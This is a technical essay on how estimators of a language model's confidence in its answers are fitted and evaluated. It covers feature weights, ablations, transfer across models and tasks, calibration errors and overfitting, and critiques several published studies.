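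The result is less clear for models that reason before answering. Kumaran tested four of them, including Gemini 3 Flash and Kimi K2, on four benchmarks. Stated confidence predicted correctness better than token probability did in four of the seven cases where both were available, probably because a single answer token's probability misses much of the uncertainty in a long chain of reasoning. Stated confidence still predicted withholding better than it predicted correctness in 15 of 16 cases. The main experiment is therefore not a good reason to drop stated confidence from an estimator for a reasoning model. Stated confidence is also worth keeping when token probabilities are unavailable, since the raw ratings did contain some information about correctness.

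In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (April 2026), Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to Gemma 3 27B's answers to 7,227 trivia questions. Adding stated confidence to token probability raised the AUROC from 0.668 to 0.832. The standardised weights were 0.51 for stated confidence and 0.10 for token probability.

However, this regression predicted the model's own yes-or-no judgement of its answer. Gemma endorsed 98% of its correct answers but also 68% of its wrong ones, so its judgement was a poor substitute for a correctness label. For predicting actual correctness, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.74 and token probability 0.76. A developer who used the model's judgements as labels would get an estimator dominated by stated confidence, and might wrongly conclude that stated confidence was the best predictor of correctness.

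The way a prompt asks for confidence also affects what the feature measures. Ghosh and colleagues compared a rating from 0 to 100, a choice of five verbal labels, and a choice between answering and passing, with a two-point penalty for a wrong answer. The numerical rating had a correlation of only 0.13 with the verbal rating and −0.07 with the decision to answer. Of 15,000 numerical ratings, 13,121 were 90 or higher, but the models passed on about 27% of the questions with those ratings.

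These were small Qwen2.5 models, and their ratings were so close to the maximum that there was little room for correlation. This may explain why Kumaran found a much stronger link between ratings and decisions in larger models. Still, a weight fitted to one way of asking for confidence may be wrong for another, even if the feature has the same name.

### Removing features from the Salesforce estimator

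If a large weight means the estimator depends on a feature, removing that feature should make the predictions worse. Zhang and colleagues tested this for their four feature families, using 3,446 runs from seven datasets. The table gives the AUROC for each family alone and for the other three combined. All 48 features together reached 0.843.

| Family | Features | Alone | All features except this family |
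|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamics | 19 | 0.794 | 0.842 |
| Position | 14 | 0.823 | 0.840 |
| Stability | 10 | 0.828 | 0.842 |
| Structure | 5 | 0.783 | 0.842 |

Removing any one family of features lowered the AUROC by at most about 0.003, far less than the standard deviation of 0.013 for the full set. With only the position and stability families, which have 24 features, half the total, the AUROC was 0.840. The families evidently carry much of the same information. The estimator did almost as well without the dynamics family, although Zhang and colleagues call it "indispensable" because the L1 penalty selected its features most often.

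The paper's discussion of the experiment also does not match its table. The text reports dynamics as the strongest single family, with an AUROC of 0.8282, but the table lists that value for stability and 0.7943 for dynamics. The text also states that every combination of families substantially improves on the best single one, but dynamics and structure together scored 0.8205, below stability alone.

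All these AUROCs are also surprisingly high. When Zhang and colleagues fitted the 48 features separately to each of the seven datasets, the AUROC averaged only 0.707. Pooling the data raised it to 0.843 but didn't improve the Brier score, which was 0.147 on the pooled data and averaged 0.143 across the separate fits.

The likely reason is that the datasets differ greatly in difficulty. The pooled AUROC therefore includes many comparisons between a success on an easy dataset and a failure on a hard one. An estimator can get these right by recognising the dataset, even if it cannot tell good runs from bad ones within it.

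A rough calculation suggests that this accounts for most of the score. The success rate is about 10% on HLE and 37% on GPQA by the earlier estimates, and the Brier scores on the other five datasets are consistent with rates of about 70 to 90%. An estimator that returned only the average success rate for each run's dataset would then have a pooled AUROC of about 0.8.

The pooled experiment therefore can't show which features predict failure within a task. Step and token counts may predict it well mainly because runs on different benchmarks have different lengths. Zhang and colleagues could test this by calculating AUROC within each dataset and averaging the results, or by giving the regression a separate intercept for each dataset. Either way, they would need to repeat the removals and measure performance within datasets.

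### Checking a coefficient

Refitting the regression on resampled data shows how much a weight depends on the particular sample. One draws a training set of the same size from the original, with replacement, and refits the weights, typically hundreds of times. If the estimator uses several answers to each question, one should draw whole questions, because answers to the same question aren't independent. Kumaran used 1,000 resamples and removed shared information again in each one, so the reported intervals include the uncertainty from that step.

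Other things being equal, a correlation of 0.9 between two features makes the standard errors of their weights about 2.3 times as large as if the features were uncorrelated, and a correlation of 0.99 makes them about 7 times as large. Resampling can reveal this uncertainty, but it can't detect a misleading weight that is stable. In the two-feature example, 1,000 answers would give the weight of −0.32 a standard error of about 0.07, so it would be negative in nearly every resample. A bias in the labels would also reappear in every resample.

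Interpreting correlated features as a group gives steadier results than interpreting them one at a time. The weights of 0.68 and −0.32 add up to about 0.37, which is the change in the score when both features rise by one standard deviation. When the second feature's correlation with correctness was 0.38 instead of 0.30, the individual weights changed to 0.31 and 0.11, but their sum rose only to about 0.41. Researchers can also average the features before fitting, though this loses some accuracy. In the original example, the average correlates at 0.36 with correctness, compared with 0.42 for the best weighted combination.

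Removal tests should also treat related features as a group and refit the regression each time. Removing one of two identical features makes no difference, which could suggest that neither matters. Removing both shows how much worse the estimator performs without the information they share. Even a large drop in performance only shows that the features help predict the label, so the test needs accurate labels and data that don't mix very different tasks.

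Claims about causes require an intervention. To find out whether an estimator penalises length, a researcher could rewrite correct answers in more words without changing their content, then recalculate the features and the confidence. A consistent fall in confidence would be due to the wording, since the answers would still be correct.

Kumaran instead intervened on the internal activations of a language model, Gemma 4. Kumaran took the difference between the model's average activations at high and low stated confidence as a direction, then removed the part it shared with a similar direction for token probability. Pushing the activations towards low confidence along the remaining direction, just before the model decided whether to give its answer, made it withhold more answers. Pushing them the other way had a smaller effect, perhaps because Gemma 4 already withheld few answers.

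In Gemma 3, the two directions were so similar (cosine similarity of about 0.80) that Kumaran didn't try to separate their effects. The Gemma 4 experiment is good evidence that something specific to stated confidence influences the decision to withhold an answer. It provides no evidence about what makes an answer correct, because the model answered before the intervention.

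## Whether learned weights carry over to other models and tasks

Fitting an estimator requires labelled answers, and a new language model or task normally requires more. Two groups tried to reuse estimators without new labels. Pedapati and colleagues at IBM kept the dataset and changed the language model, while Zhang and colleagues at Salesforce kept the language model and changed the task. Successful reuse would save labelling work, and it might also suggest that the weights reflect something general about how language models fail.

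### From one language model to another

In the IBM rankings, the top features on each dataset are mostly the same across language models. Pedapati and colleagues inferred that a regression trained on one model's answers should work on another's, which would allow a single "universal" estimator per dataset. That doesn't necessarily follow, because two regressions can have the same feature ranking but very different weights.

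To test the idea, they applied each regression unchanged to the answers of the other three models. The table gives the AUROC of each model's own regression and then the range for the three regressions trained on the other models.

| Dataset | Llama 2 13B | Flan-UL2 | Mistral 7B | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.88; 0.84–0.87 | 0.95; 0.91–0.94 | 0.81; 0.80 | 0.96; 0.94–0.95 |
| SQuAD | 0.83; 0.79–0.82 | 0.80; 0.80–0.83 | 0.84; 0.78–0.81 | 0.91; 0.89–0.91 |
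| CoQA | 0.92; 0.87–0.90 | 0.87; 0.79–0.86 | 0.81; 0.78–0.81 | 0.95; 0.92–0.93 |
| Natural Questions | 0.85; 0.83–0.85 | 0.93; 0.90–0.91 | 0.83; 0.81–0.83 | 0.93; 0.91–0.92 |

On TriviaQA, Llama 2's regression reached 0.94 on Flan-UL2's answers, compared with 0.95 for Flan-UL2's own regression. On CoQA it reached only 0.79, compared with 0.87, the largest drop in the table. The average drop over the 48 transfers was about 0.02. In 45 of them, the transferred regression still beat the best existing score, although the existing scores may have been unusually weak in this study.

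Shared feature rankings don't explain these results well. Llama 2 and Flan-UL2 have the same top three features in the same order on CoQA, yet transfer between them worked worst on that dataset. The summarisation models BART and Pegasus have different leading features, but exchanging their regressions changed the AUROC by at most 0.02. BART's regression had an AUROC of only 0.57 on BART's own CNN/Daily Mail summaries but 0.77 on Pegasus's, the same as Pegasus's own regression. Weights learned from data in which the features barely predicted the label therefore worked as well as weights learned from much more predictive data, which suggests that the weights' exact values matter little.

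The AUARC results for SQuAD contain large differences that the paper doesn't explain. On Llama 2's answers, the four regressions have similar AUROCs, between 0.79 and 0.83, but their AUARCs are 0.65 for GPT-4's regression, 0.68 for Llama 2's own, 0.89 for Flan-UL2's and 0.90 for Mistral's. The AUARCs should also be similar, because all four regressions rank the same answers about equally well. An AUARC of 0.90 with an AUROC of 0.82 implies that Llama 2 got about three quarters of the questions right. Rejecting answers at random would then give an AUARC of about 0.75, which is higher than the 0.65 reported for GPT-4's regression.

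Someone may have mixed up the rows and columns. Swapping the training and test models wherever GPT-4 isn't involved would remove the jumps. AUARC would then range from 0.62 to 0.68 for Llama 2's answers and from 0.89 to 0.96 for Flan-UL2's and Mistral's.

A bigger gap is that Pedapati and colleagues report ECE only for each model's own regression, so their evidence for a universal estimator covers only how well it ranks answers. A regression fitted to a weak model may rank a stronger model's answers well and still give them confidences that are far too low.

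### From one task to another

Zhang and colleagues do report calibration. They trained their estimator on agent runs from one benchmark and applied it to the others without retraining. The table gives ECE, then AUROC, for the reduced version and GPT-4.1.

| Trained on | Tested on | Transferred | Trained directly on the test task |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | HotpotQA | 0.070, 0.732 | 0.082, 0.729 |
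| SimpleQA | StrategyQA | 0.064, 0.681 | 0.055, 0.665 |
| SimpleQA | GPQA | 0.304, 0.629 | 0.102, 0.706 |
| MMLU-Pro | StrategyQA | 0.028, 0.689 | 0.055, 0.665 |
| MMLU-Pro | MATH500 | 0.081, 0.792 | 0.048, 0.816 |
| MMLU-Pro | HLE | 0.504, 0.645 | 0.031, 0.644 |

The estimator trained on SimpleQA did as well on HotpotQA as one trained on HotpotQA directly. Both benchmarks ask factual questions whose answers an agent can look up. The SimpleQA estimator failed on GPQA, where its AUROC of 0.629 was hardly better than the 0.614 of the last-step token probability, which needs no labels, and its confidences were off by 0.30 on average.

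When tested on HLE, the estimator trained on MMLU-Pro had the same AUROC as one trained directly on HLE, but its ECE was 0.504 instead of 0.031. The estimator trained on HLE was also poorly calibrated on SimpleQA, with an ECE of 0.65, although its AUROC of 0.70 was not far below the 0.75 of direct training. Across all 56 pairs of benchmarks, transfer lowered the average AUROC from 0.72 to 0.66 and raised the average ECE from 0.07 to 0.24.

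Zhang and colleagues explain the successful transfers by similarity between tasks. In a two-dimensional plot of the features, runs from SimpleQA and HotpotQA lie close together, and runs from GPQA lie apart from both. They attribute the good transfer from MMLU-Pro to StrategyQA to the short answers that both require. They proposed these explanations after seeing the results, and some results don't fit. HLE lies near MMLU-Pro in the plot, yet calibration collapsed in transfer between the two. Two tasks can produce similar features and still differ in how often runs with those features succeed.

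How well an estimator transfers between tasks also depends on the language model. With GPT-4.1, an estimator trained on GPQA had an AUROC of 0.58 on SimpleQA, but with GPT-4o the same transfer reached 0.79. Task similarity alone can't explain that difference. Each of these tests used the same language model for training and testing, so they don't show how well an estimator transfers when both the model and the task change.

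### How ranking can survive when calibration fails

Bayes' rule shows why a new task can ruin calibration without affecting the ranking. If a share π of runs succeed, the log-odds of success for a run with features x are

ln(P(x | success) / P(x | failure)) + ln(π / (1 − π))

The first term depends on how typical the features are of successes compared with failures. If this comparison is the same in both tasks and only the success rate differs, the old weights are still right. Only the intercept has to change, by

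Δb = ln(π_new / (1 − π_new)) − ln(π_old / (1 − π_old))

Changing the intercept adds the same number to every run's log-odds, so the order of the runs, and therefore the AUROC, stays the same. But the confidences can change a lot. The table shows three hypothetical runs for which the old intercept is 2.6 too high.

| Transferred confidence | Log-odds | Log-odds after correction | Corrected confidence |
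|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | −0.41 | −3.01 | 0.05 |
| 0.60 | 0.41 | −2.19 | 0.10 |
| 0.80 | 1.39 | −1.21 | 0.23 |

A correction of about this size would suit the estimator that Zhang and colleagues transferred from MMLU-Pro to HLE. If about 10% of HLE runs succeed, as estimated earlier, and the estimator was overconfident throughout, its ECE of 0.504 implies an average confidence of about 0.60.

A correction calculated from the two success rates alone would be too large. The Brier score on MMLU-Pro is consistent with a success rate of about 85%, and a drop from 85% to 10% gives a Δb of −3.9. But the estimator had already lowered its average confidence from about 0.85 to 0.60, so the features must have partly reflected the greater difficulty of HLE.

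A safer method is to label some runs from the new task, keep the weights fixed, and choose the intercept that makes the average confidence equal to the share of successes. This needs few labels because it estimates only one number. With 50 labelled runs and a true success rate of 10%, the standard error of the observed rate is

√(0.1 × 0.9 / 50) ≈ 0.04

which is small beside an error of 0.50. Temperature scaling, which has no intercept, couldn't make this repair. With more labels, one can also multiply the old log-odds by a fitted slope. A slope below 1 pulls the confidences closer together if the features are less informative on the new task, and any positive slope preserves the ranking.

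Zhang and colleagues leave light fine-tuning on the new task to future work. *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (2026) studies how to repair confidence scores with labelled questions. One of its experiments trains a scorer on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and transfers it to the harder MATH set.

Adjusting the intercept of the model trained on SimpleQA could correct its average confidence on GPQA, but its AUROC would stay at 0.629. Getting closer to the 0.706 reached by training directly on GPQA would require new weights.

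### A general calibrator

Zhang and colleagues also trained one estimator on seven benchmarks and tested it on the eighth, GAIA, without using any GAIA labels. The table compares this general calibrator with estimators trained on GAIA.

| Estimator | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last-step probability | 0.382 | 0.375 | 0.607 |
| Trained on GAIA, all 48 features | 0.169 | 0.265 | 0.620 |
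| Trained on GAIA, selected features | 0.142 | 0.233 | 0.686 |
| General, all 48 features | 0.128 | 0.250 | 0.636 |
| General, selected features | 0.118 | 0.245 | 0.647 |

The paper emphasises the general calibrator's ECE, which is the lowest in the table. But the best estimator trained on GAIA has a better Brier score and is better at ranking runs.

The difference in ECE is also weak evidence, because GAIA has only 165 runs. If the runs were spread evenly over ten bins, chance variation in each bin's success rate would give even a perfectly calibrated estimator an ECE of roughly 0.09. Chance would add even more to the ECE of the directly trained estimators if Zhang and colleagues calculated their ECE separately for each fold of 33 runs.

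Judging by the last-step scores, about 36% of GAIA runs succeeded. A constant forecast of 0.36 would have a Brier score of about 0.23, so none of the estimators clearly beats it. But that forecast requires knowing GAIA's success rate, which the general calibrator was not given. By the same kind of estimate, about two thirds of its training runs succeeded, and a constant forecast of two thirds would have an ECE of about 0.3 on GAIA. The general calibrator's ECE was much lower. Its training benchmarks had success rates from about 10% to 90%, so it could learn which features go with difficult tasks.

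The general calibrator is therefore a reasonable choice for a new task without labels. It may not be the best one for ranking, since an estimator trained on MMLU-Pro alone had an AUROC of 0.679 on GAIA. But nobody could have known to pick that estimator without GAIA labels, and its ECE was 0.204.

### Would equal weights transfer as well?

Zhang and colleagues conclude from these tests that the general calibrator captures a transferable "uncertainty grammar". Research in psychology offers a simpler explanation for successful transfer. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, Dawes (1979) compared regression with formulas whose weights were not fitted to the outcome. Each formula used standardised predictors, and the researchers chose beforehand whether each weight was positive or negative. The table gives correlations between prediction and outcome. The random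 weights have the chosen signs but random sizes, and their column averages 10,000 draws.

| Outcome | Cases | Predictors | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression, on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis of neurosis or psychosis | 861 | 11 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| First-year grades of graduate students | 90 | 10 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings of graduate students | 111 | 3 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

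Equal weights beat regression for both groups of students but did clearly worse for the psychiatric patients, who were by far the largest sample. Dawes notes that regression needs about 15 to 20 cases per predictor before it does better than equal weights. *Robustness of equal weights* (Cook, 2013) quotes Daniel Kahneman's summary of this work, that an equal-weight formula is likely to be just as accurate as regression on new cases, though the results for the patients were an exception.

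Equal weights work because predictions change little when the weights move away from their best values, as long as the signs stay right. Dawes gives the example of X + 2Y and 2X + Y, which correlate at 0.80 even if X and Y are unrelated. If X and Y are standardised and correlate with each other at ρ, the two sums correlate at

(4 + 5ρ) / (5 + 4ρ)

Suppose two similar overlap features have equal variance and a correlation of 0.9. A score that weights the first feature twice as much as the second then has a correlation of 0.99 with a score that does the reverse. Two estimators could therefore disagree about which feature matters more and still rank answers almost identically.

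This could explain most of the IBM results. The signs of the coefficients are easy to guess, because overlap should count in favour of an answer, while more distinct meanings or a contradiction should count against it. Many of the features are probably strongly correlated. Transfer between models may then show only that agreement goes with correctness for all of them, not that they fail in the same way. BART's regression also worked on Pegasus's summaries, which fits this explanation.

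The signs of the coefficients on the Salesforce features, such as step length, are harder to predict. Some failed transfers suggest that the features' relationships to success change between tasks. With all 48 features, the estimator trained on SimpleQA had an AUROC of 0.47 on MATH500, slightly worse than chance. It should have done clearly better if its dominant features had kept their relationship to success.

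A baseline with equal weights would show how much the fitted weights contribute. For the IBM features, it would work as follows:

- Standardise the eleven features on the new model's answers, which doesn't require labels.
- Add up the five overlap features and subtract the five counts of meanings and the contradiction feature.
- Compare the AUROC of this sum with that of the transferred regression and that of the model's own regression, on the same answers.

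The transfer would show that the sizes of the weights carry information that holds across models only if the transferred regression ranked answers clearly better than the sum did. Even then, that information might come from the labels, since a weight that reflects a bias in ROUGE could transfer as well as one that reflects correctness.

Judging by sample size, equal weights would probably have the best chance against the Salesforce estimators, which had fewer than ten labelled examples per feature when trained on a single benchmark. The L1 penalty compensates for this, though, by discarding many of the features. The IBM regressions had about 90 examples per feature, well above the level at which Dawes expects regression to outperform equal weights.

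Neither group reports such a baseline, and it is unclear whether anyone else has run one for confidence in language models' answers. *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification* comes closest, comparing a plain average of ten scores with a logistic regression on the same scores. It measures both by the area under the precision-recall curve, where guessing would give about 0.62 to 0.66. On two question-answering datasets, where the scores mostly point the same way, the regression led by only 0.01 to 0.04. On MNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, averaging the scores from ten narrower questions gave 0.46, while the regression reached 0.91. In a separate check, correcting the signs by hand raised the average from 0.51 to 0.82, so the signs accounted for most of the gap.

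This comparison isn't a suitable baseline for the transfer results. The regression predicts the right label rather than whether an answer is correct, the researchers averaged the scores without standardising them, and they fitted and tested each regression on the same model and dataset. The missing test would take little extra work, because Pedapati and colleagues have already computed all the features and labels it requires.

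## Overfitting as the number of features grows

Pedapati and colleagues tried giving their regression up to 256 tokens of each prompt as features, in addition to the eleven computed from the answers. The gains were minimal at best and performance fell in some cases, so they left the results out of the paper. They suspect overfitting, because the regression now had hundreds of features. With 1,000 training cases, the number of features per case rose from 0.011 to as much as 0.27.

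### Why the prompt tokens may not have helped

Overfitting can explain why performance fell, but the lack of any real gain may come from how the tokens are encoded. A tokeniser replaces each token with its number in the vocabulary, and the order of the vocabulary is mostly arbitrary. If the regression treats these numbers as quantities, a weight on the token in position 17 means that the log-odds of a correct answer change linearly with the token's number. Token 20,000 would count twice as much as token 10,000, which makes no sense as a rule about correctness. The same word would also get a different weight if it moved one position along.

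Pedapati and colleagues don't describe how they encoded the tokens, but they mention "100s of features". This fits one number per position much better than the usual alternative, which gives every token in the vocabulary its own 0-or-1 feature. For Llama 2's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, that alternative would add tens of thousands of features.

The effective number of features may also have been much smaller than 267 on some datasets, because a feature with the same value in every case can't affect the ranking. Every Natural Questions prompt began with the same five example questions and answers, and the question itself is usually only a dozen or so tokens long. The datasets with passages have far more varying tokens, but their prompts put the passage before the question, so cutting a long prompt at 256 tokens could remove the question.

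Training on 5,000 questions instead of 1,000 would help separate the two explanations, and each dataset has at least 7,800. If overfitting was the whole problem, the token features should start to help. If they carry no usable information, the AUROC should return to its level with eleven features and stay there. Another test is to shuffle the token features between questions, which turns them into pure noise. If performance stayed the same, the original features were no better than noise.

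### How extra features distort the weights

Suppose that in a small training set, every correct answer has an overlap in wording above 0.6 and every wrong answer has one below it. The formula

log-odds = w × (overlap − 0.6)

then puts every case on the right side for any positive w, and a larger w always lowers the log loss. A correct answer with an overlap of 0.7 gets a confidence of 0.73 if w is 10 and 0.993 if w is 50. No finite weight is the best one, so without a penalty the weight grows until the software stops. Statisticians call this perfect separation.

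A single feature rarely separates the cases, but many features together can do so by chance. Sur and Candès (2018), in *A Modern Maximum-Likelihood Theory for High-dimensional Logistic Regression*, explain that if the features have no relation to the labels, separation becomes almost certain in large samples once the number of features exceeds half the number of cases. With 500 random features per answer, a logistic model can fit about 1,000 coin flips perfectly. A logistic probe with 4,096 activations could fit random labels for about 8,000 answers, if the activations varied independently. Separation takes fewer features if some of them predict the labels.

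The weights are too large even before separation occurs. Sur and Candès fitted a logistic regression without a penalty to 4,000 simulated cases with 800 independent features, and the fitted weights were centred on about 1.5 times the true ones. With one feature for every ten cases, the factor was 1.17.

If every weight were too large by the same factor, the ranking wouldn't change. But each weight also has random error, and with hundreds of features these errors add up. The table shows the effect on new cases. The inflation factors come from Sur and Candès, and the other columns are approximate values calculated from their formulas.

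| Features per case | Inflation of weights | Correlation between fitted and true log-odds | AUROC | Share correct when the confidence is 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 95% |
| 0.1 | 1.17 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 87% |
| 0.2 | 1.50 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 75% |

Temperature scaling on held-out data could correct most of the overconfidence in the last column, but not the loss of AUROC.

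These results depend on the features' total predictive strength, not on how many of them are predictive. The example closely matches the IBM regression, whose AUROC with eleven features also averaged 0.88 on the question-answering tasks. If the token features were pure noise and all 256 varied independently, an unpenalised regression should have lost more than 0.06 in AUROC. A loss that large hardly fits the minimal improvement with occasional drops that Pedapati and colleagues describe. Their software may have applied a penalty by default, or the effective number of features may have been smaller than 256.

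Too many features also make unimportant ones look important. In another simulation with 800 features and 4,000 cases, half the features had no relation to the outcome. The weight of such a feature had a standard deviation of 4.75 between samples, 1.8 times the 2.66 that the classical formula predicts. These features were significant at the 5% level in the standard test 10.8% of the time, about twice as often as they should have been.

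### How many cases are enough?

A common rule of thumb is to have at least ten events per feature, where events are cases with the rarer outcome. For a language model that is usually right, the events are its wrong answers. According to Sur and Candès, the rule comes from simulation studies, one later study suggested that fewer events might be enough, and another disputed the rule altogether.

The table shows the results of applying the rule to the IBM and Salesforce estimators. The IBM figures are based on the assumption that 30% of the answers in the study were wrong, and the Salesforce figures are based on the earlier estimates of the success rates.

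| Estimator | Training cases | Features | Features per case | Events per feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM, answers only | 1,000 | 11 | 0.011 | 27 |
| IBM, with prompt tokens | 1,000 | 267 | 0.27 | 1.1 |
| Salesforce, HLE | 400 | 48 | 0.12 | 0.8 |
| Salesforce, GAIA | 132 | 48 | 0.36 | 1.0 |
| Salesforce, general calibrator | 3,446 | 48 | 0.014 | 24 |

Counting events rather than cases matters most for HLE. It has three times as many training cases as GAIA but slightly fewer events per feature, because so few of its runs succeed.

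Sur and Candès conclude that the rule of ten is invalid when there are many features. Their simulations don't test the rule directly, because they have fewer than ten events per feature. About half of the cases have each outcome, so the simulation with 4,000 cases and 800 features has only 2.5 events per feature, and the one with a feature for every ten cases has 5. The results do refute the looser belief that five or ten cases per feature are enough. Their theory also implies some inflation at ten events per feature, but less than in either simulation.

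The rule is also meant for regressions without a penalty. The Salesforce estimators had about one event per feature on two benchmarks but still worked to some extent because a penalty kept their weights small.

### The claim that more features can't hurt

Zhang and colleagues and Mbacke and colleagues both give theoretical reasons for using more information. Zhang and colleagues prove that if the features include last-step confidence, the best possible predictor based on all of them has a Brier score and log loss at least as good as the best one based on last-step confidence alone, because an ideal predictor can ignore a useless feature.

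The proof covers a predictor that outputs the true probability of success for every combination of features. An actual estimator learns its weights from a few hundred runs, which don't show for certain which features it should ignore. In 132 runs, a feature unrelated to success will typically have a correlation with it of about 0.09, positive or negative. The largest of 48 such correlations will be about 0.2 if the features are independent. A real correlation of 0.15 would be hard to distinguish from these chance correlations in 132 runs but easy to detect in 3,446.

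An ideal predictor gives the true probability that an answer is correct given the available features, so it is perfectly calibrated whichever features are available. Additional informative features improve its ability to tell good answers from bad ones, which lowers the Brier score. Mbacke and colleagues make a similar claim about calibration, that such features can't worsen it and can improve it, but even for the ideal predictor only the first part is right.

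Zhang and colleagues also argue that the ideal estimator can only get better as a run gets longer. This doesn't follow for their features, because every new step replaces the previous 48 numbers. For example, the last-step confidence after four steps generally can't be recovered from the numbers computed after five. The argument would work for an estimator that also kept the earlier numbers.

They do address finite samples in another proof, which limits how much worse an L1-penalised regression can do on new runs than on its training runs. The main part of the limit is

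2 · B · R · √(2 ln(2d) / n)

where B is the largest allowed sum of the absolute weights, R is the largest absolute value of any feature, d is the number of features and n is the number of training runs. The number of features matters surprisingly little here. Going from 48 features to 4,096 raises the limit by only about 40% if the total weight stays the same, which helps explain why penalising the weights can work even with very many features.

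However, the result is too weak to be a useful guarantee for this estimator. With 400 runs, features between −3 and 3, and weights whose absolute values add up to 2, the formula gives 1.8, which is more than the log loss of 0.69 from forecasting 0.5 for every run.

### When fewer features did better

The clearest evidence that extra features can make an estimator worse is the comparison between the full Salesforce estimator, which uses an L2 penalty, and the reduced version, which uses an L1 penalty. The table gives the average number of features the L1 version kept, out of 48, and each version's AUROC.

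| Benchmark | Runs | Features kept | AUROC, all features | AUROC, selected features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 165 | 4.8 | 0.620 | 0.686 |
| HotpotQA | 500 | 7.6 | 0.714 | 0.729 |
| HLE | 500 | 8.2 | 0.617 | 0.644 |
| MMLU-Pro | 500 | 13.8 | 0.728 | 0.749 |
| SimpleQA | 500 | 14.4 | 0.727 | 0.752 |
| MATH500 | 500 | 15.2 | 0.788 | 0.816 |
| StrategyQA | 500 | 15.2 | 0.670 | 0.665 |
| GPQA | 448 | 23.4 | 0.704 | 0.706 |

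The L1 version had a higher AUROC on seven of the eight benchmarks, and a lower Brier score and ECE on all eight. The gain was largest on GAIA, which has the fewest runs, and close to zero on GPQA, where the penalty removed the fewest features. The paper's description of its methods gives a typical range of 15 to 25 selected features, but only three of the eight averages in its results are that high.

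Extra features did less harm when there was more training data. Dropping features raised the AUROC on GAIA by only 0.011 for the general calibrator, which was trained on 3,446 runs, compared with 0.066 for the estimators trained on GAIA. This is consistent with overfitting, although the two pairs of estimators were also trained on different tasks.

The L1 version of the general calibrator kept 29.6 features on average, about six times as many as the 4.8 kept by the version trained on GAIA. GAIA has so few runs that the penalty had to be strong enough to remove accidental patterns, and it probably removed some weak but real ones too, so more than five aspects of a run may matter there. Other factors also affect how many features are kept, since the calibrators for HotpotQA and StrategyQA kept very different numbers even though each dataset has 500 runs. On StrategyQA the number also varied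 widely between repetitions, with a standard deviation of 6.3.

Mbacke and colleagues had a similar experience when they added question embeddings, the vectors they use to find similar past questions, as features. They saw no consistent improvement, and suggest that such long vectors may require more complex models and much more training data.

The embeddings may also not have helped because the record on similar questions already contains some of the same information. That record had added only a little to stated confidence. If a question's topic provides little further information about whether the answer is correct, its embedding won't help much even with unlimited data. Mbacke and colleagues could check this by fitting the classifier to increasing amounts of data and seeing whether the embeddings begin to help.

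### A few general features among thousands

In *Toward Better Generalisation in Uncertainty Estimators*, Ha and Vo (2025) started with thousands of features from a language model's hidden state and wanted to know whether a handful of more general ones would help the estimator work on new tasks.

They took the 4,096-value hidden state at the last token of the answer from a middle layer of Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B. For multiple-choice questions, they added five features: the probabilities of the four options, sorted from highest to lowest, and their entropy. For short answers, they added four features: the average and maximum of two measures of the model's uncertainty about each token. The estimator was a random forest, not a logistic regression, so these results show what happens to useful features in a large set but don't test the theory of inflated weights.

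The table gives AUROCs for Llama 2 when Ha and Vo trained the estimator on one dataset and tested it on another. RACE tests reading comprehension, and SWAG tests common-sense prediction of what happens next. The last column gives the AUROC of an estimator trained on the test dataset's own training questions, using only the hidden state.

| Trained on | Tested on | Hidden state only | With general features | Trained on the test dataset |
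|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | TriviaQA | 0.669 | 0.782 | 0.796 |
| TriviaQA | SQuAD | 0.733 | 0.789 | 0.798 |
| MMLU | RACE | 0.671 | 0.698 | 0.746 |
| RACE | SWAG | 0.534 | 0.514 | 0.776 |

In the first two rows, four additional features almost closed the gap with an estimator trained on the test dataset. The general features raised the accuracy of the estimator's verdicts in 33 of the 36 transfers and the AUROC in 32. All four drops in AUROC were for Llama 2 on transfers that involved SWAG.

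However, calibration mostly got worse. ECE rose in 30 of the 36 transfers, for example from 0.08 to 0.15 between SQuAD and TriviaQA. Ha and Vo consider the differences negligible because every ECE was below 0.2, but an average error of 0.15 is large for anyone who needs a probability. Some of the increase may have a harmless cause. An estimator that learned nothing useful for the new task may return about 0.5 for every answer, which gives a low ECE if half the answers are correct.

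Ha and Vo expected the general features to help most when combined with fewer hidden-state features. They compared three versions: the 300 hidden-state values most correlated with the labels, all 4,096 values from one layer, and 20,480 values from five layers. The gain in accuracy from the general features followed the expected order in 24 of the 36 transfers.

They then used Shapley values to measure how much each feature contributed to the predictions. For Mistral on MMLU, the average contributions of the five general features added up to 0.17 when used alongside 300 hidden-state values, 0.05 alongside 4,096 and 0.01 alongside 20,480. The general features still ranked at or near the top, but the number of other features had reduced their influence.

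This may be because random forests often consider only a random subset of the features each time a tree divides the cases. The subset's size is commonly the square root of the total number of features. At that size, the chance that a subset includes at least one of the five general features is about 25% with 305 features, 8% with 4,101 and 3% with 20,485. Logistic regression considers every feature at once, so it doesn't have this particular problem.

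In some cases the general features also ranked low. None of them came first for Llama 2 on SWAG in any of the three versions. For Mistral on Winogrande, a set of common-sense questions about ambiguous sentences, one of the four ranked only about 400th out of 20,484. Ha and Vo believe that the estimator gives the general features too little weight, and that this is the main reason for their mixed results.

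A low rank isn't always a mistake. The five features share much of their information because the four option probabilities add up to 1 and the entropy is calculated from them. The forest can do without the lowest probability and lose no information if it uses the other three.

On SWAG, the low weights may even have been right for the training data, because the hidden state predicted correctness well there, with an AUROC of 0.776. But the patterns the forest learned from it didn't carry over to other datasets. More training questions from SWAG wouldn't fix this, and neither would cross-validation on SWAG, because the patterns would hold in every fold. Detecting the problem requires testing on a different dataset.

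Ha and Vo also counted how many verdicts changed when they added the general features. In one transfer between RACE and SWAG with Llama 2, 473 of about 2,000 verdicts changed from wrong to right and 443 from right to wrong. Nearly half the verdicts changed for a net gain of 30, so the estimator was close to guessing with or without the extra features.

None of their versions used the general features alone. A logistic regression on just four or five of those features would be a natural comparison, and it might do as well on new tasks as a model that uses both the hidden state and the general features.

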